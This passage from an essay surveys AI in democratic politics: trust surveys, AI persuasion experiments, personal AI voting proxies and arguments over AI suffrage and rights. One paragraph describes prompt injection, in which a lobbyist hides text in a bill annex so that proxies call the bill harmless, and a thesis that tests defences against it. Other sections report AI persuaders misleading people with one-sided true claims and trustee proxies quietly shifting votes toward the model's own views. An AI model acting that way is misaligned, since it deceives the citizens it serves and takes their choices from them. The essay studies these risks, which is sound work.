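The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, found in its 2025 surveys that 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, according to *How the World Lives with AI*. In a later round with 1,103 people from 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives do. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them.

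Only 8.4% chose a human who would decide for them, though, while 49.7% chose an AI that explains the issues and leaves the decision to them. The answers mostly show that people want to decide for themselves. Among the few who wanted someone else to decide, about three in ten chose an AI over a human. Another question told participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, and 65.8% still said it should never set the rules that everyone lives under. The organisation warns that the sample is not representative, since 67% of participants were under 35 and all had internet access.

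#### An experiment on control

Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react to AI in government with an experiment on 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three short texts, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some texts described how human officials do the work now. Others described AI doing it and the advantages of using AI. Some of the AI texts also warned that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

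Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased people's feeling of having lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Among those who read the warning about dependency, 81.6% felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials. Under all three warnings, trust was lower than among people who read about human officials, and 65.6% to 70.5% of people wanted the state to use less AI, depending on the warning.

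The researchers call this pattern "failure by success", because early gains may lead governments to expand AI until the public notices the costs. The experiment supports the idea only in part. It measured how people respond to a warning on the day they read it, and the texts about human officials had no matching warning about lost files or hopeless appeals. The tasks were also administrative, so the results give little direct evidence about an AI that makes laws. They do show that people can trust a government more while feeling less in control of it.

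### A candidate that can out-argue voters

All of these safeguards depend on voters being able to judge an AI officeholder for themselves, which would be harder if the system were very good at changing their minds.

In four experiments first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The first three experiments, which *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes in detail, concerned British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader who might be human or AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

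| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned and practised for about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

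The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

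In a follow-up after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The experiments also used only text, between strangers paid to take part, and did not test whether AI can change how people vote.

Even so, a machine candidate could use this skill on a scale that no human can match. At 14 minutes each, AI Steve's 10,000 simultaneous conversations would come to about 43,000 an hour, enough to reach a whole British constituency in under two hours if everybody agreed to talk, though AI Steve's own result suggests that not everybody would. Voters may also resent the approach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the United States and Britain, 1,800 British respondents on average leaned slightly towards agreeing that campaign outreach had tried to pressure them.

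Human candidates can campaign with the same AI, so persuasive skill does not by itself give an AI candidate an advantage. The greater danger comes after the election. A human member has to find time to defend an unpopular vote, while an AI member could explain it at length to every annoyed constituent, and do so again whenever the effect wore off. Voters are supposed to correct their representative, but the AI could persuade them to accept its decisions instead. It could mislead them without lying, by giving a long list of true claims that all support one side. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the companies that supply persuasive AI could gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

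The experiment with human-length messages suggests a possible election law that limits how much and how quickly an AI candidate or officeholder can write to each voter. The contest would still be unequal, because the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and most candidates are less persuasive than that.

### If the system were perfectly competent

Engineers might fix some of the faults behind these objections. A system that made no factual errors, reported its reasoning truthfully, never flattered anyone and changed only when the law allowed would not send odd replies to constituents. Auditors could rely on its explanations, and copies in 300 planning offices would not repeat the same mistake about clay soils.

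A corrupt operator could misuse even a competent system, and a more capable system would carry out corrupt instructions more effectively. Engineers could build it to refuse improper instructions, but whoever defined "improper" would gain much of the power the operator lost. If the system set its own definition and nobody could overrule it, the system would hold that power.

Competence also wouldn't settle disputes about values. Even if an AI could predict exactly how many jobs a new airport would bring and how many people it would keep awake, it couldn't work out from those numbers how much lost sleep the jobs are worth, because residents who agree on the facts can still disagree about that.

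Philosophers disagree about whether making better decisions would entitle an AI to hold office. Some judge political arrangements by their results, and on that view it would be hard to justify keeping a human minister whose worse decisions lead to more deaths. Others, such as David Estlund, argue that knowing best does not entitle anybody to rule, since people can reasonably reject an expert's authority even when the expert is right. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, a popular reason for having humans decide was that the decisions affect them and not the AI. That argument is stronger for legislators than for judges, who are supposed to have no stake in their cases.

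Democracies already give power to people whom voters cannot remove, including judges and central bankers. They usually limit these people to tasks that elected officials have defined, and either require them to publish their reasons or allow appeals against their decisions. A competent AI system could fit that pattern fairly well in a narrow post, such as checking whether bids for public contracts meet a published specification, if a human heard complaints. The objections that would hold even for a competent system apply mainly to posts whose holders decide what the public's goals should be.

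## Could each citizen be represented by an AI of their own?

An AI proxy speaks or votes for one citizen. Each citizen would supply their own goals, so the proxy would not have to choose the public's goals. If this worked, a country could put hundreds of questions a year to its citizens without expecting them to read hundreds of bills.

### Three versions of the idea

The physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018 in response to the way elections bundle policies. A voter who likes one candidate's health plan and the other's policing plan has to accept one candidate's whole programme. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* explains that bundles save voters a lot of effort, but that none of them may suit a particular voter. Under Hidalgo's plan, a software agent, or "digital twin", would take over that effort so that citizens could choose policy by policy.

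In their AI Frontiers essay, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders start with a more modest idea, an AI assistant that helps people decide how to vote on ballot measures. There could then be far more measures, and they could offer several options instead of yes or no. More speculatively, they imagine a legislature in which millions of AI proxies debate and vote. They also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations, though none of these could easily correct a proxy that misunderstood them.

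Lavi makes the most far-reaching proposal, a "democratic swarm" of AI proxies that would vote on every bill. Each owner would decide how much freedom to give their proxy. A constitution that is hard to change would protect basic principles from sudden swings in opinion. She admits that the plan is nearly paradoxical, because somebody would have to win power to set up the system and then give that power away. She responds with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the chance of success may be slight but is zero if nobody develops the idea.

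### How a proxy would cast a vote

Suppose a parliament is considering a bill to double the local tax on second homes. The proxy of a nurse in a seaside town might work as follows.

1. The proxy interviews her and stores what it learns. She has told it that local families can't afford to buy homes, and that she dislikes taxes on people who have saved.
2. It reads the bill and notices an exemption for homes that their owners let to tourists for most of the year.
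3. It checks whether her position is clear. Her two opinions conflict here, so it asks her which matters more. If they had agreed, it might have voted without consulting her.
4. In some versions it bargains with other proxies, perhaps for a lower rate on inherited homes.
5. It votes and tells her what it did, and she can override the vote before the count closes.

A public website called Habermolt already does something similar, though it produces statements rather than laws. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the answers. The agent runs at intervals and joins any discussion on which it assesses that it has enough information. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may draft a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the drafts. The site then picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares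 the drafts in pairs. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions had ever used this power to revise one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. If owners don't look, their proxies control the votes in practice, even though the owners keep formal authority. Corrections also came too late for some purposes, because changing an agent's memory affected only its future contributions. A legislature could let owners change their votes for a week before the count closes, but that would help only the people who check.

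Proxies that read bills are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in a text it has to read. A lobbyist might slip a sentence into an annex that leads proxies to describe the bill as harmless. The thesis on augmented democracy simulates such attacks with data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment and tests defences such as a detector for injected text.

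Letting people override their proxies is also hard to combine with a secret ballot. Lavi replies to worries about privacy that banks and armies already manage digital security, and that people now care less about keeping their politics private. But secrecy also protects voters from bribes and threats, since an employer who wants to buy a vote cannot check how anyone voted. Owners can correct a proxy only if they can see a record of what it did, and an employer could demand to see the same record.

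### Shareholder votes as a nearer test

Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers usually vote on company matters without asking them. Vanguard, a large American fund manager, ran a pilot that let investors pick a voting policy, and only 2% of those eligible did so. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI proxy instead.

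From what investor *i* has told it, the proxy would estimate the probability *π*ᵢ that the investor supports a proposal. If *v*ᵢ is that investor's share of the fund, the fund's overall support is

Σ *v*ᵢ*π*ᵢ.

The fund could use the probabilities as they are or round each one to a yes or a no, and this choice can change the result. Suppose three investors own 60%, 25% and 15% of a fund, and their probabilities of supporting a proposal are 0.55, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. Without rounding, support is 0.33 + 0.05 + 0.06, or 44%, and the proposal fails. With rounding, the largest investor counts as a yes and the other two as no, so the proposal passes with 60%.

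This proposal has no results yet, but company votes are a sensible place to try it, because most small investors have almost no say now and a mistaken vote on a company's climate report does less damage than a bad law. Researchers could also ask investors how they would have voted and compare the answers with the AI proxies' votes. The results would be less informative about political equality, because votes in a fund are weighted by the money invested. It is unclear who would be legally responsible if a proxy misrepresented an investor.

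### How well can a model predict one person's politics?

Early evidence that AI can predict a citizen's policy preferences was encouraging but limited. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between random pairs drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The models' predictions were more accurate than assuming that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. Beating that assumption is a low standard for a proxy, and the models are now several generations old.

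A broader test gave worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then asked both the twins and the people new questions. The 19 studies involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, including the sharing of misinformation and attitudes toward hiring algorithms. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. Correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

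| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were 75% accurate, but a model with no information about the person reached 73%. Correlations were even lower on political questions. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or views far from the centre. Their errors were also systematic. On average, the twins' answers showed more willingness to pay tax for health care, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring, than their humans' answers did.

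This was a hard test, because the original questions were mostly about personality, reasoning and economic choices. A proxy that had interviewed its owner about housing would have better information to go on when a housing bill came up. Waiting for better models may not be enough, though, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than the older GPT-4.1 in the same study.

Models do better at the narrower job of recommending a party to someone whose policy views they have been given. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), the model's recommendation matched that of an expert model for just under 70% of respondents, and for just over 10% it risked a worse match with their views. For a slim majority, it recommended a party closer to their views than the one they supported. A proxy that voted on this basis would overrule many people's choices. Some may have chosen badly, but others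 may have cared about a leader's honesty, which a list of policy views leaves out.

#### Delegates and trustees

Some designers would rather have a proxy act as a trustee than as a delegate, voting as its owner might with more time and knowledge. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two with 100 fictional American voters. In one version of the trustee, the model scored how well off a voter would be in each of six five-year periods if a policy passed, and again if it failed. It then added up the scores for each option,

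*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + … + *α*⁵*u*₅,

where *α* is the weight on the future, and voted for the option with the higher total.

Whoever sets *α* can determine how a citizen's proxy votes. Suppose the model gives a van driver scores of 30, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 if a fuel tax passes, and 50 in every period if it fails. With *α* at 1, the totals are 340 and 300, so the proxy votes for the tax. With *α* at 0.5, they are about 80 and 98, so it votes against.

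Trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards expert opinion where experts largely agree, as on limiting carbon emissions, and towards the model's own default position on contested questions such as immigration. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched that default 19% of the time under the delegate and nearly 62% under the trustee. For Democratic profiles, the match fell from 92% to 86%. Low-income profiles also shifted more than high-income ones. The voters were fictional and the models are old, so the exact figures matter little today, but a trustee of this kind could turn a conservative's vote into a liberal one without her noticing, while supposedly serving her interests.

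### When errors change the result

Consider a referendum in which 52% of voters want yes and 48% want no. Let *a* be the share of yes-voters whom the proxies misread as no, and *b* the share of no-voters whom they misread as yes. The proxies will report a yes vote of

0.52(1 − *a*) + 0.48*b*.

If the proxies are right 80% of the time and their errors are random, *a* and *b* are both 0.2. The reported result is 51.2 to 48.8, so the margin shrinks but yes still wins. Suppose instead that the proxies read every no-voter correctly but misread a tenth of yes-voters. The result is then 46.8 to 53.2, and no wins, even though the proxies have misread about 5% of voters instead of 20%. Their supplier could truthfully advertise them as almost 95% accurate.

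Less one-sided errors can also reverse the result. If the proxies misread 25% of yes-voters and 15% of no-voters, they are still right about 80% of the time, but yes gets only 46.2%. A gap like this could arise if yes-voters were poorer or less educated on average, since Peng and colleagues found lower accuracy for those groups. In a small electorate, random errors alone can reverse the result. With 1,000 voters and proxies that are right 80% of the time, no would win about one time in six.

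An election authority could look for such a bias by asking a random sample of citizens how they would vote and comparing their answers with their proxies' votes. If proxies misread a tenth of yes-voters, a sample of 2,000 would show about 104 errors in one direction and none in the other, which would be easy to detect. The authority would have to ask people before they saw their proxies' votes, and the method works only if people have views of their own.

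### Would proxies keep people in control?

Even if every proxy were accurate, people might still lose influence to larger organisations. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, makes this argument in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Companies and states also pursue goals, so they would probably have AIs working for them too, and they could pay for stronger ones. Someone who sued a large company might then have a cheap model arguing against the most expensive one on the market.

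Kulveit thinks that if companies had more capable AI than citizens, their advantage would be greater than the one large companies already get from hiring better lawyers. A company today relies on human thinking, so a person suing it may outwit the people on the other side. AI would remove that limit. Equally capable models would not fully solve the problem, because a company could run thousands of copies that share information and work towards one aim, whereas citizens' proxies serve owners who want different things. He presents this as a bet, since nobody has a good theory of how AI systems of unequal ability would bargain, and he still thinks personal proxies would help somewhat.

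In a reply to Kulveit's post, one commenter suggests that a government could run the system, giving each citizen an equally powerful AI with adjustable values. The AIs would debate under fixed rules in a legislature as large as the population. The commenter agrees that an unregulated system would favour the rich and the reckless, and would want the government to ban it.

In such a legislature, a company would have no proxy and a billionaire would have only one, but giving each citizen one proxy does not guarantee equal influence. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 simulated debates in which agents divided a budget between four priorities. Although each agent spoke once per round, an agent pulled the final budget closer to its owner's wishes if the owner had told it to write at length, cooperate less or ask for specific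 numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than on models from four other companies. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference.

Fixed rules could remove some of these advantages. A government could limit the length of messages, shuffle the speaking order and require all proxies to use the same model. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, because some citizens have good reason to want a firm advocate, but if everyone chose one, the proxies might never agree. The number of proxies is also a problem. If ten million each sent one 50-word message, every proxy would have 500 million words to read per round. Anthis and colleagues suggest committees, as in existing parliaments, but have not tested this, and whoever designed the committees would gain some power over the outcome.

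The rules would also apply only inside the legislature. A company could still threaten to close a factory, or use persuasive AI to change what citizens want, and their proxies would then faithfully pass on the new opinions. Another commenter points out that even if everyone's adviser were equally clever, rich people could use theirs for strategies that need a lot of capital. However, a third argues that personal AIs with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. That seems plausible for tenants who share a landlord, since their proxies could quickly form a union, but less so for a whole electorate that disagrees about what it wants.

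The government would be the greatest risk, because it would run everybody's proxy and changing a single instruction could alter millions of votes. The reply therefore works only if the state already serves its citizens and they can stop it from tampering with their proxies. Kulveit similarly thinks people will need a state committed to empowering them. Equal proxies might help such a state listen to its citizens, but citizens would need another way to keep control of it, such as elections in which they cast their own votes.

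### If citizens stop forming views

Suppose parliament votes on licences for deep-sea mining, and the nurse has never thought about the subject. Her proxy can extrapolate from what she has said about fishing and jobs, but she has no existing opinion for it to represent. If most bills are like this, the proxies will supply much of the public's opinion themselves. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words.

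Theorists of deliberative democracy value debate partly because it changes what people want. A shopkeeper who opposes a bus lane may change their mind after hearing from a neighbour in a wheelchair, or may persuade the neighbour that a different street would be better. If their proxies settle the question for them, neither learns anything. The proxies may not argue much, either. Anthis and colleagues asked simulated agents to draft open-ended policies, and the agents agreed so quickly that every debate ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets to get lasting disagreement.

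They also ran an experiment with 746 people, which gives some evidence on how much people learn when a proxy speaks for them. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining a discussion with AI agents, and by 13.9 points after an agent interviewed and represented them. The difference is statistically significant but small. However, these people had just answered questions on the topic and knew more would follow. Somebody whose proxy votes on 300 bills while she is at work would have much less reason to think about any of them. Participants were fairly content with their agents. They rated the process 6.9 out of 10 when an agent represented them and 7.6 when they took part themselves, although one felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

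Schneier and Sanders worry that people would lose the habit of democracy and might come to believe a proxy's account of what they think. The usual measure of accuracy, how often the proxy and the person agree, would not reveal this. If the nurse starts to take her opinions from her proxy, the two will agree more often and the proxy will appear more accurate.

But few citizens deliberate about most bills now. A proxy that asked the nurse a few good questions every month might make her think about politics more than an election every four or five years does. Fulay, Demir and colleagues similarly argue that investors might take more interest if a proxy explained its votes and pointed out the proposals that matter to them. The effect would depend largely on how often the proxy asked, and suppliers might find that customers prefer one that leaves them alone.

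Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI should help citizens deliberate, not substitute machine judgment for human choice. This avoids most of the problems above, but people with long shifts or small children have less time to take part, which is the difficulty Hidalgo wanted to solve. A law could try to combine the two approaches by letting proxies vote only on minor bills, and by making each proxy's authority lapse every year unless its owner had personally answered questions on a few of those bills. Some people would forget to renew and lose their say on minor bills, probably including many who don't vote now.

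## Do AI systems have a claim to vote?

An AI proxy votes only because its owner has a vote, so people who want AI systems to have votes of their own need a different justification.

Supporters of AI suffrage could argue that AI voters would improve decisions. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks when AI should have voting power, and suggests that it might process more information than human voters, avoid some of their biases and represent future generations. But a town that wants better decisions about its reservoir can get them from an AI adviser. Giving the AI a vote would add only the power to outvote residents who had heard its advice and disagreed. A stronger argument would be that some AI systems are owed a vote, as adult citizens are whether or not they use it wisely, but this depends on who belongs to the demos, or political community.

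### Affected by decisions, or subject to them

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A law requiring companies to delete any AI model more than five years old would certainly affect the models, but it is less clear that they have interests. A system that plans delivery routes has an interest in surviving in a thin sense, because it is organised around an aim that deletion would frustrate. But a virus has an interest in defeating a vaccine in the same sense, and that does not give it a claim to vote on vaccination.

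The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone bound by a body's rules. On a purely legal reading, that means every legal person. AI systems would then join the demos only if a legislature made them legal persons. Utah's ban on AI personhood would therefore exclude them there, whatever they were like. Companies would have a claim too, as would the river that New Zealand has made a legal person. This reading also lets the people in power decide who may challenge them.

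A stricter reading covers only those who can follow the law and accept it as legitimate. Following it is partly a technical problem. The legal scholar Henry Prakken concluded in 2017 that self-driving cars would struggle with Dutch traffic law because its rules conflict and are often vague, but AI systems have since become much better at interpreting vague text. Accepting the law as legitimate is harder, because it requires more than obeying to avoid harm. Many taxpayers, for example, believe that the state has a right to collect taxes. An AI system that obeyed the law only to avoid retraining would not be accepting it as legitimate.

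The political theorists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither principle can settle whether AI belongs in the demos. Before asking whether a decision affects or binds an AI system, we need to know whether it can be wronged politically, which they call political patiency, and whether it can make political judgments and act on them, which they call political agency. An entity can have one without the other.

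| | Can others wrong it politically? | Can it judge and act politically? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes |
| Toddler | Yes | Not yet |
| Conscious machine without political judgment | Yes | No |
| Machine that reasons well about justice but has no experiences | No, if this requires consciousness | Yes |
| River | No | No |

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think a plausible account needs both conditions. Supporters of the all-affected principle want people to control what happens to them, and only agents can exercise control. Supporters of the all-subjected principle want to protect people's freedom, and only beings with an interest in freedom can lose it. A conscious machine without political judgment might therefore deserve legal protection, or a human guardian to speak for it, but it would be unable to use a vote.

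They also consider what gives a being interests of the right kind. They find the capacity for conscious experience a more plausible requirement than the ability to plan one's own life, because requiring that ability would imply that the interests of small children don't count. Under the all-affected principle, AI systems' claim to vote would then depend on whether they are conscious, and researchers have no agreed way to find out.

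### Membership without feelings

The philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, try to avoid the question of consciousness. They start from the work of John Rawls, an American philosopher who wanted a conception of justice that people of different religions and philosophies could all accept. Rawls tied full and equal membership of society to two abilities, which he called the moral powers:

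- A sense of justice is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act on them for their own sake.
- A conception of the good is a view of what makes a life worthwhile. The second power is the ability to form such a view, revise it and pursue it.

Cooperation requires a sense of justice, because people without one would see no reason to respect other people's aims. It also requires people to have aims of their own that cooperation could advance.

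Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires feelings. A citizen who opposes a law because it denies one religion equal liberty has to understand the principle and act on it, but doesn't have to feel anything in doing so. A painter who cares about her work but not about her own happiness still has a conception of the good. An AI system without experiences could similarly devote itself to research, and would benefit from an income because it could buy computing time.

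They also ask what would follow if Rawls's account required consciousness as well. If AI systems had worked alongside people for years, obeyed the rules, and asked for a share of the proceeds to spend on their own projects, the humans would have to reply that the systems may contribute but never receive anything, because nobody can confirm that they feel. The humans couldn't prove their own consciousness to a determined sceptic either.

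A critic could answer that this is unfair only if there is somebody to treat unfairly. Nobody owes a combine harvester a share of the grain it helps to harvest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument depends on AI systems being different from the harvester because they could ask for a justification and offer one in return. The disagreement is about whether exchanging reasons is enough for membership, or whether the outcome must also matter to the participant in a way that it can feel. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar favour the view that exchanging reasons is enough, partly because they consider consciousness too controversial to build into a shared idea of citizenship. But leaving it out is controversial too, since many people think consciousness is what gives anybody moral status.

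None of this supports giving today's systems the vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar judge that current models analyse moral questions well but behave too inconsistently to have a sense of justice. They call the idea of a model pursuing its own conception of the good over something like a human lifetime "presently fanciful". They expect these two powers to appear only if developers deliberately design systems to have them.

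If developers did so, the resulting "artificial persons" would be entitled to "full political enfranchisement" under Rawls's test. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply extending human rights to them, because those rights suit beings who have bodies, die, and depend on one another. An artificial person might live indefinitely, return to an earlier version of itself, or make copies, which would also make its votes hard to count. They tentatively propose rethinking what humans and artificial persons would owe each other, and ask whether the two groups might need separate constitutions.

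It remains unsettled whether an artificial person should have an ordinary vote. Separate arrangements for supposedly equal people have a bad history, and an artificial person offered something other than a vote could reasonably ask whether it was a second-class member.

### Emma's missing vote

Bradley and Saad (2025) approach the question through a fictional AI called Emma in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. In 2080, a company named OpenMind creates her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is a whole-brain emulation, a program that reproduces the causal structure of a brain. The science of the time strongly suggests that she is conscious, and her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. To make her safe, OpenMind tests her in virtual worlds, sometimes deceiving her into thinking that she has escaped. The company erases her memory and adjusts her mind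 when she makes a choice it dislikes, and then sells her labour.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma, including "wrongful disenfranchisement". They argue that rational agents with capacities like hers have a significant interest in having a say in the social arrangements that affect them. Laws and economic rules shape Emma's whole existence, but she cannot vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord. OpenMind doesn't even let her develop political views, because that might anger customers.

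The argument is persuasive largely because Bradley and Saad describe Emma as having experiences and judgment much like a human's, so she meets both of Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg's conditions. Her case suggests that being software is not enough to disqualify somebody from voting, but we can learn little from it about language models, which nobody copied from a brain. Bradley and Saad extend their concerns to advanced successors of today's models, arguing that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. A small chance may be a good reason to avoid cruelty, but it is a weaker reason to grant a vote, because every vote given by mistake reduces the influence of people who certainly have a claim.

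#### Designing a voter's opinions

Suppose Emma gets the vote and the country holds a referendum on whether humans should keep final control over AI systems. In the story, when she starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI, OpenMind deletes the belief. She would then vote with the opinions the company had left her, which would in effect give the company an extra vote. If OpenMind stopped editing her opinions, the vote would be her own, but the company would give up one of its main ways of keeping her safe, and she might come to support something dangerous.

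Developers might try to avoid this conflict by training a system to be honest and law-abiding without shaping its political views. That could work for a vote on library opening hours, but it would fail in the referendum, because "humans should keep final control" is both a safety rule and one of the options on the ballot.

Asking Emma what she wants would not help much. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza and designed to want to plunge into the sun. Designers could also make an AI that was content without a vote. Bradley and Saad doubt that such consent can justify much, because the process that produces it has to begin before the system can agree to anything. An AI's demand for the vote would be similarly hard to interpret, since the AI might only be repeating what people have written about suffrage.

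Bradley and Saad think there is a strong presumption against creating systems like Emma until somebody has solved these problems, and they do not conclude that a government should build her and give her the vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite a 2026 declaration that also opposes designing AI systems that would deserve personhood. A wide range of political and civil organisations endorsed it.

### The case against AI voters

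#### No interests of its own

One objection to letting current AI systems vote is that they have no stake in the result. A chatbot loses nothing if a city closes its swimming pool, while residents lose a place to swim.

The claim that AI systems have no stake in politics is easily confused with the claim that they are not competent to vote, which is much harder to defend. Britain doesn't test anyone's understanding before an election, and in 2006 it abolished the rule that a person's mental state could make them legally incapable of voting. A man with advanced dementia may understand less of the ballot paper than a language model does. If he can vote, incompetence is a poor reason for excluding the model. But he has a stake in politics that the model apparently lacks, because he can be cold, frightened or lonely, and a cut to care-home funding can hurt him.

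Such cases fit less easily into Rawls's theory. He included children because they have the potential to develop the moral powers, but he put off a full discussion of people who will never have them. Critics including Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum found this inadequate. A society that based membership on the moral powers alone might accept a capable machine as a member and struggle to explain why a severely disabled woman is one.

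The objection about interests would no longer apply if AI systems became conscious. It would also fail if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that a system can have aims of its own without feeling anything.

#### Preferences fixed by the maker

In *Robotic personhood and its potential impact to democracy*, Szentgáli-Tóth argues against making robots citizens, partly because the people who create a robot's software largely determine its character, its mental capacity and how independently it can decide. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that parents, schools and churches shape human voters too, and argue that nobody needs complete freedom from influence as long as they can revise the views they were given. They suspect that AI systems might revise their views more easily than people, who rarely change their whole outlook.

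Some human voters have faced the same objection. In the eighteenth century, the jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that the very poor had no will of their own because others could control how they voted. Opponents of women's suffrage later claimed that wives would vote as their husbands told them. In 1872 Britain adopted the secret ballot, which protected tenants from their landlords.

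A secret ballot would not protect an AI voter from its maker. The company could run the system in private before the election to see how it would vote, then retrain it if it disliked the result. Parents have no such power over their children. Parents also disagree with one another, so no family sets the opinions of a large part of the electorate, but one company's training might. This makes the objection much stronger against AI systems than it was against tenants or wives.

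#### Human self-government

Lebrun considers the objection that AI voters would threaten self-rule. People may want to govern themselves even if they do it badly, and if AI voters decided a close election, humans could end up with a government that most of them had voted against. Lebrun also considers the concern that legitimate power requires a right to revoke it and to demand reasons for its use.

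Fear of losing a majority does not justify excluding people who have a right to vote. White South Africans lost control of the government in 1994, when adults of every race could vote for the first time. They had no right to keep that control, because the people they had excluded were their equals. If some AI systems had an equally good claim to vote, humans could not fairly exclude them just to stay in charge.

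The value of self-government is a better reason not to create such systems, and to demand strong evidence before admitting any. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a state may limit immigration but may not bring in guest workers and deny them political rights indefinitely. By analogy, a country could refuse to build artificial persons, but if it built them and put them to work, it could not cite self-government as a reason to keep denying them the vote.

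### Rights to own, trade and sue

AI systems could also have rights well short of the vote. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for certain wrongs. Their main reason is human safety. They think humans and powerful AI systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, although both would be better off at peace.

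Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to humans, and the second is its value to the AI systems.

| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI systems keep the peace, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI systems attack, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. Humans do better by attacking in both cases. The same is true for the AI systems, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

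Now suppose that peace also allows trade worth *g* to each side. Peace is then worth 3 + *g*, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack if *g* is greater than 1. In that case, neither side would want to break a peace that it expected the other to keep. Each side would still fight back if it expected an attack, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

Economic rights matter here because they make trade possible. An AI system has little use for payment if it cannot own anything, and little reason to trust a promise of payment if it cannot sue. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would have little effect on safety, presumably because it would give AI systems nothing to gain from cooperating. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they note that companies and states already have the economic rights they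 propose for AI systems.

The model depends on people continuing to have something AI systems want. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city, and wonder whether the same might be true of artificial persons. If an AI system could make almost everything it wanted for less than it would cost to buy from humans, *g* might fall below 1, in which case the rights would no longer keep the peace.

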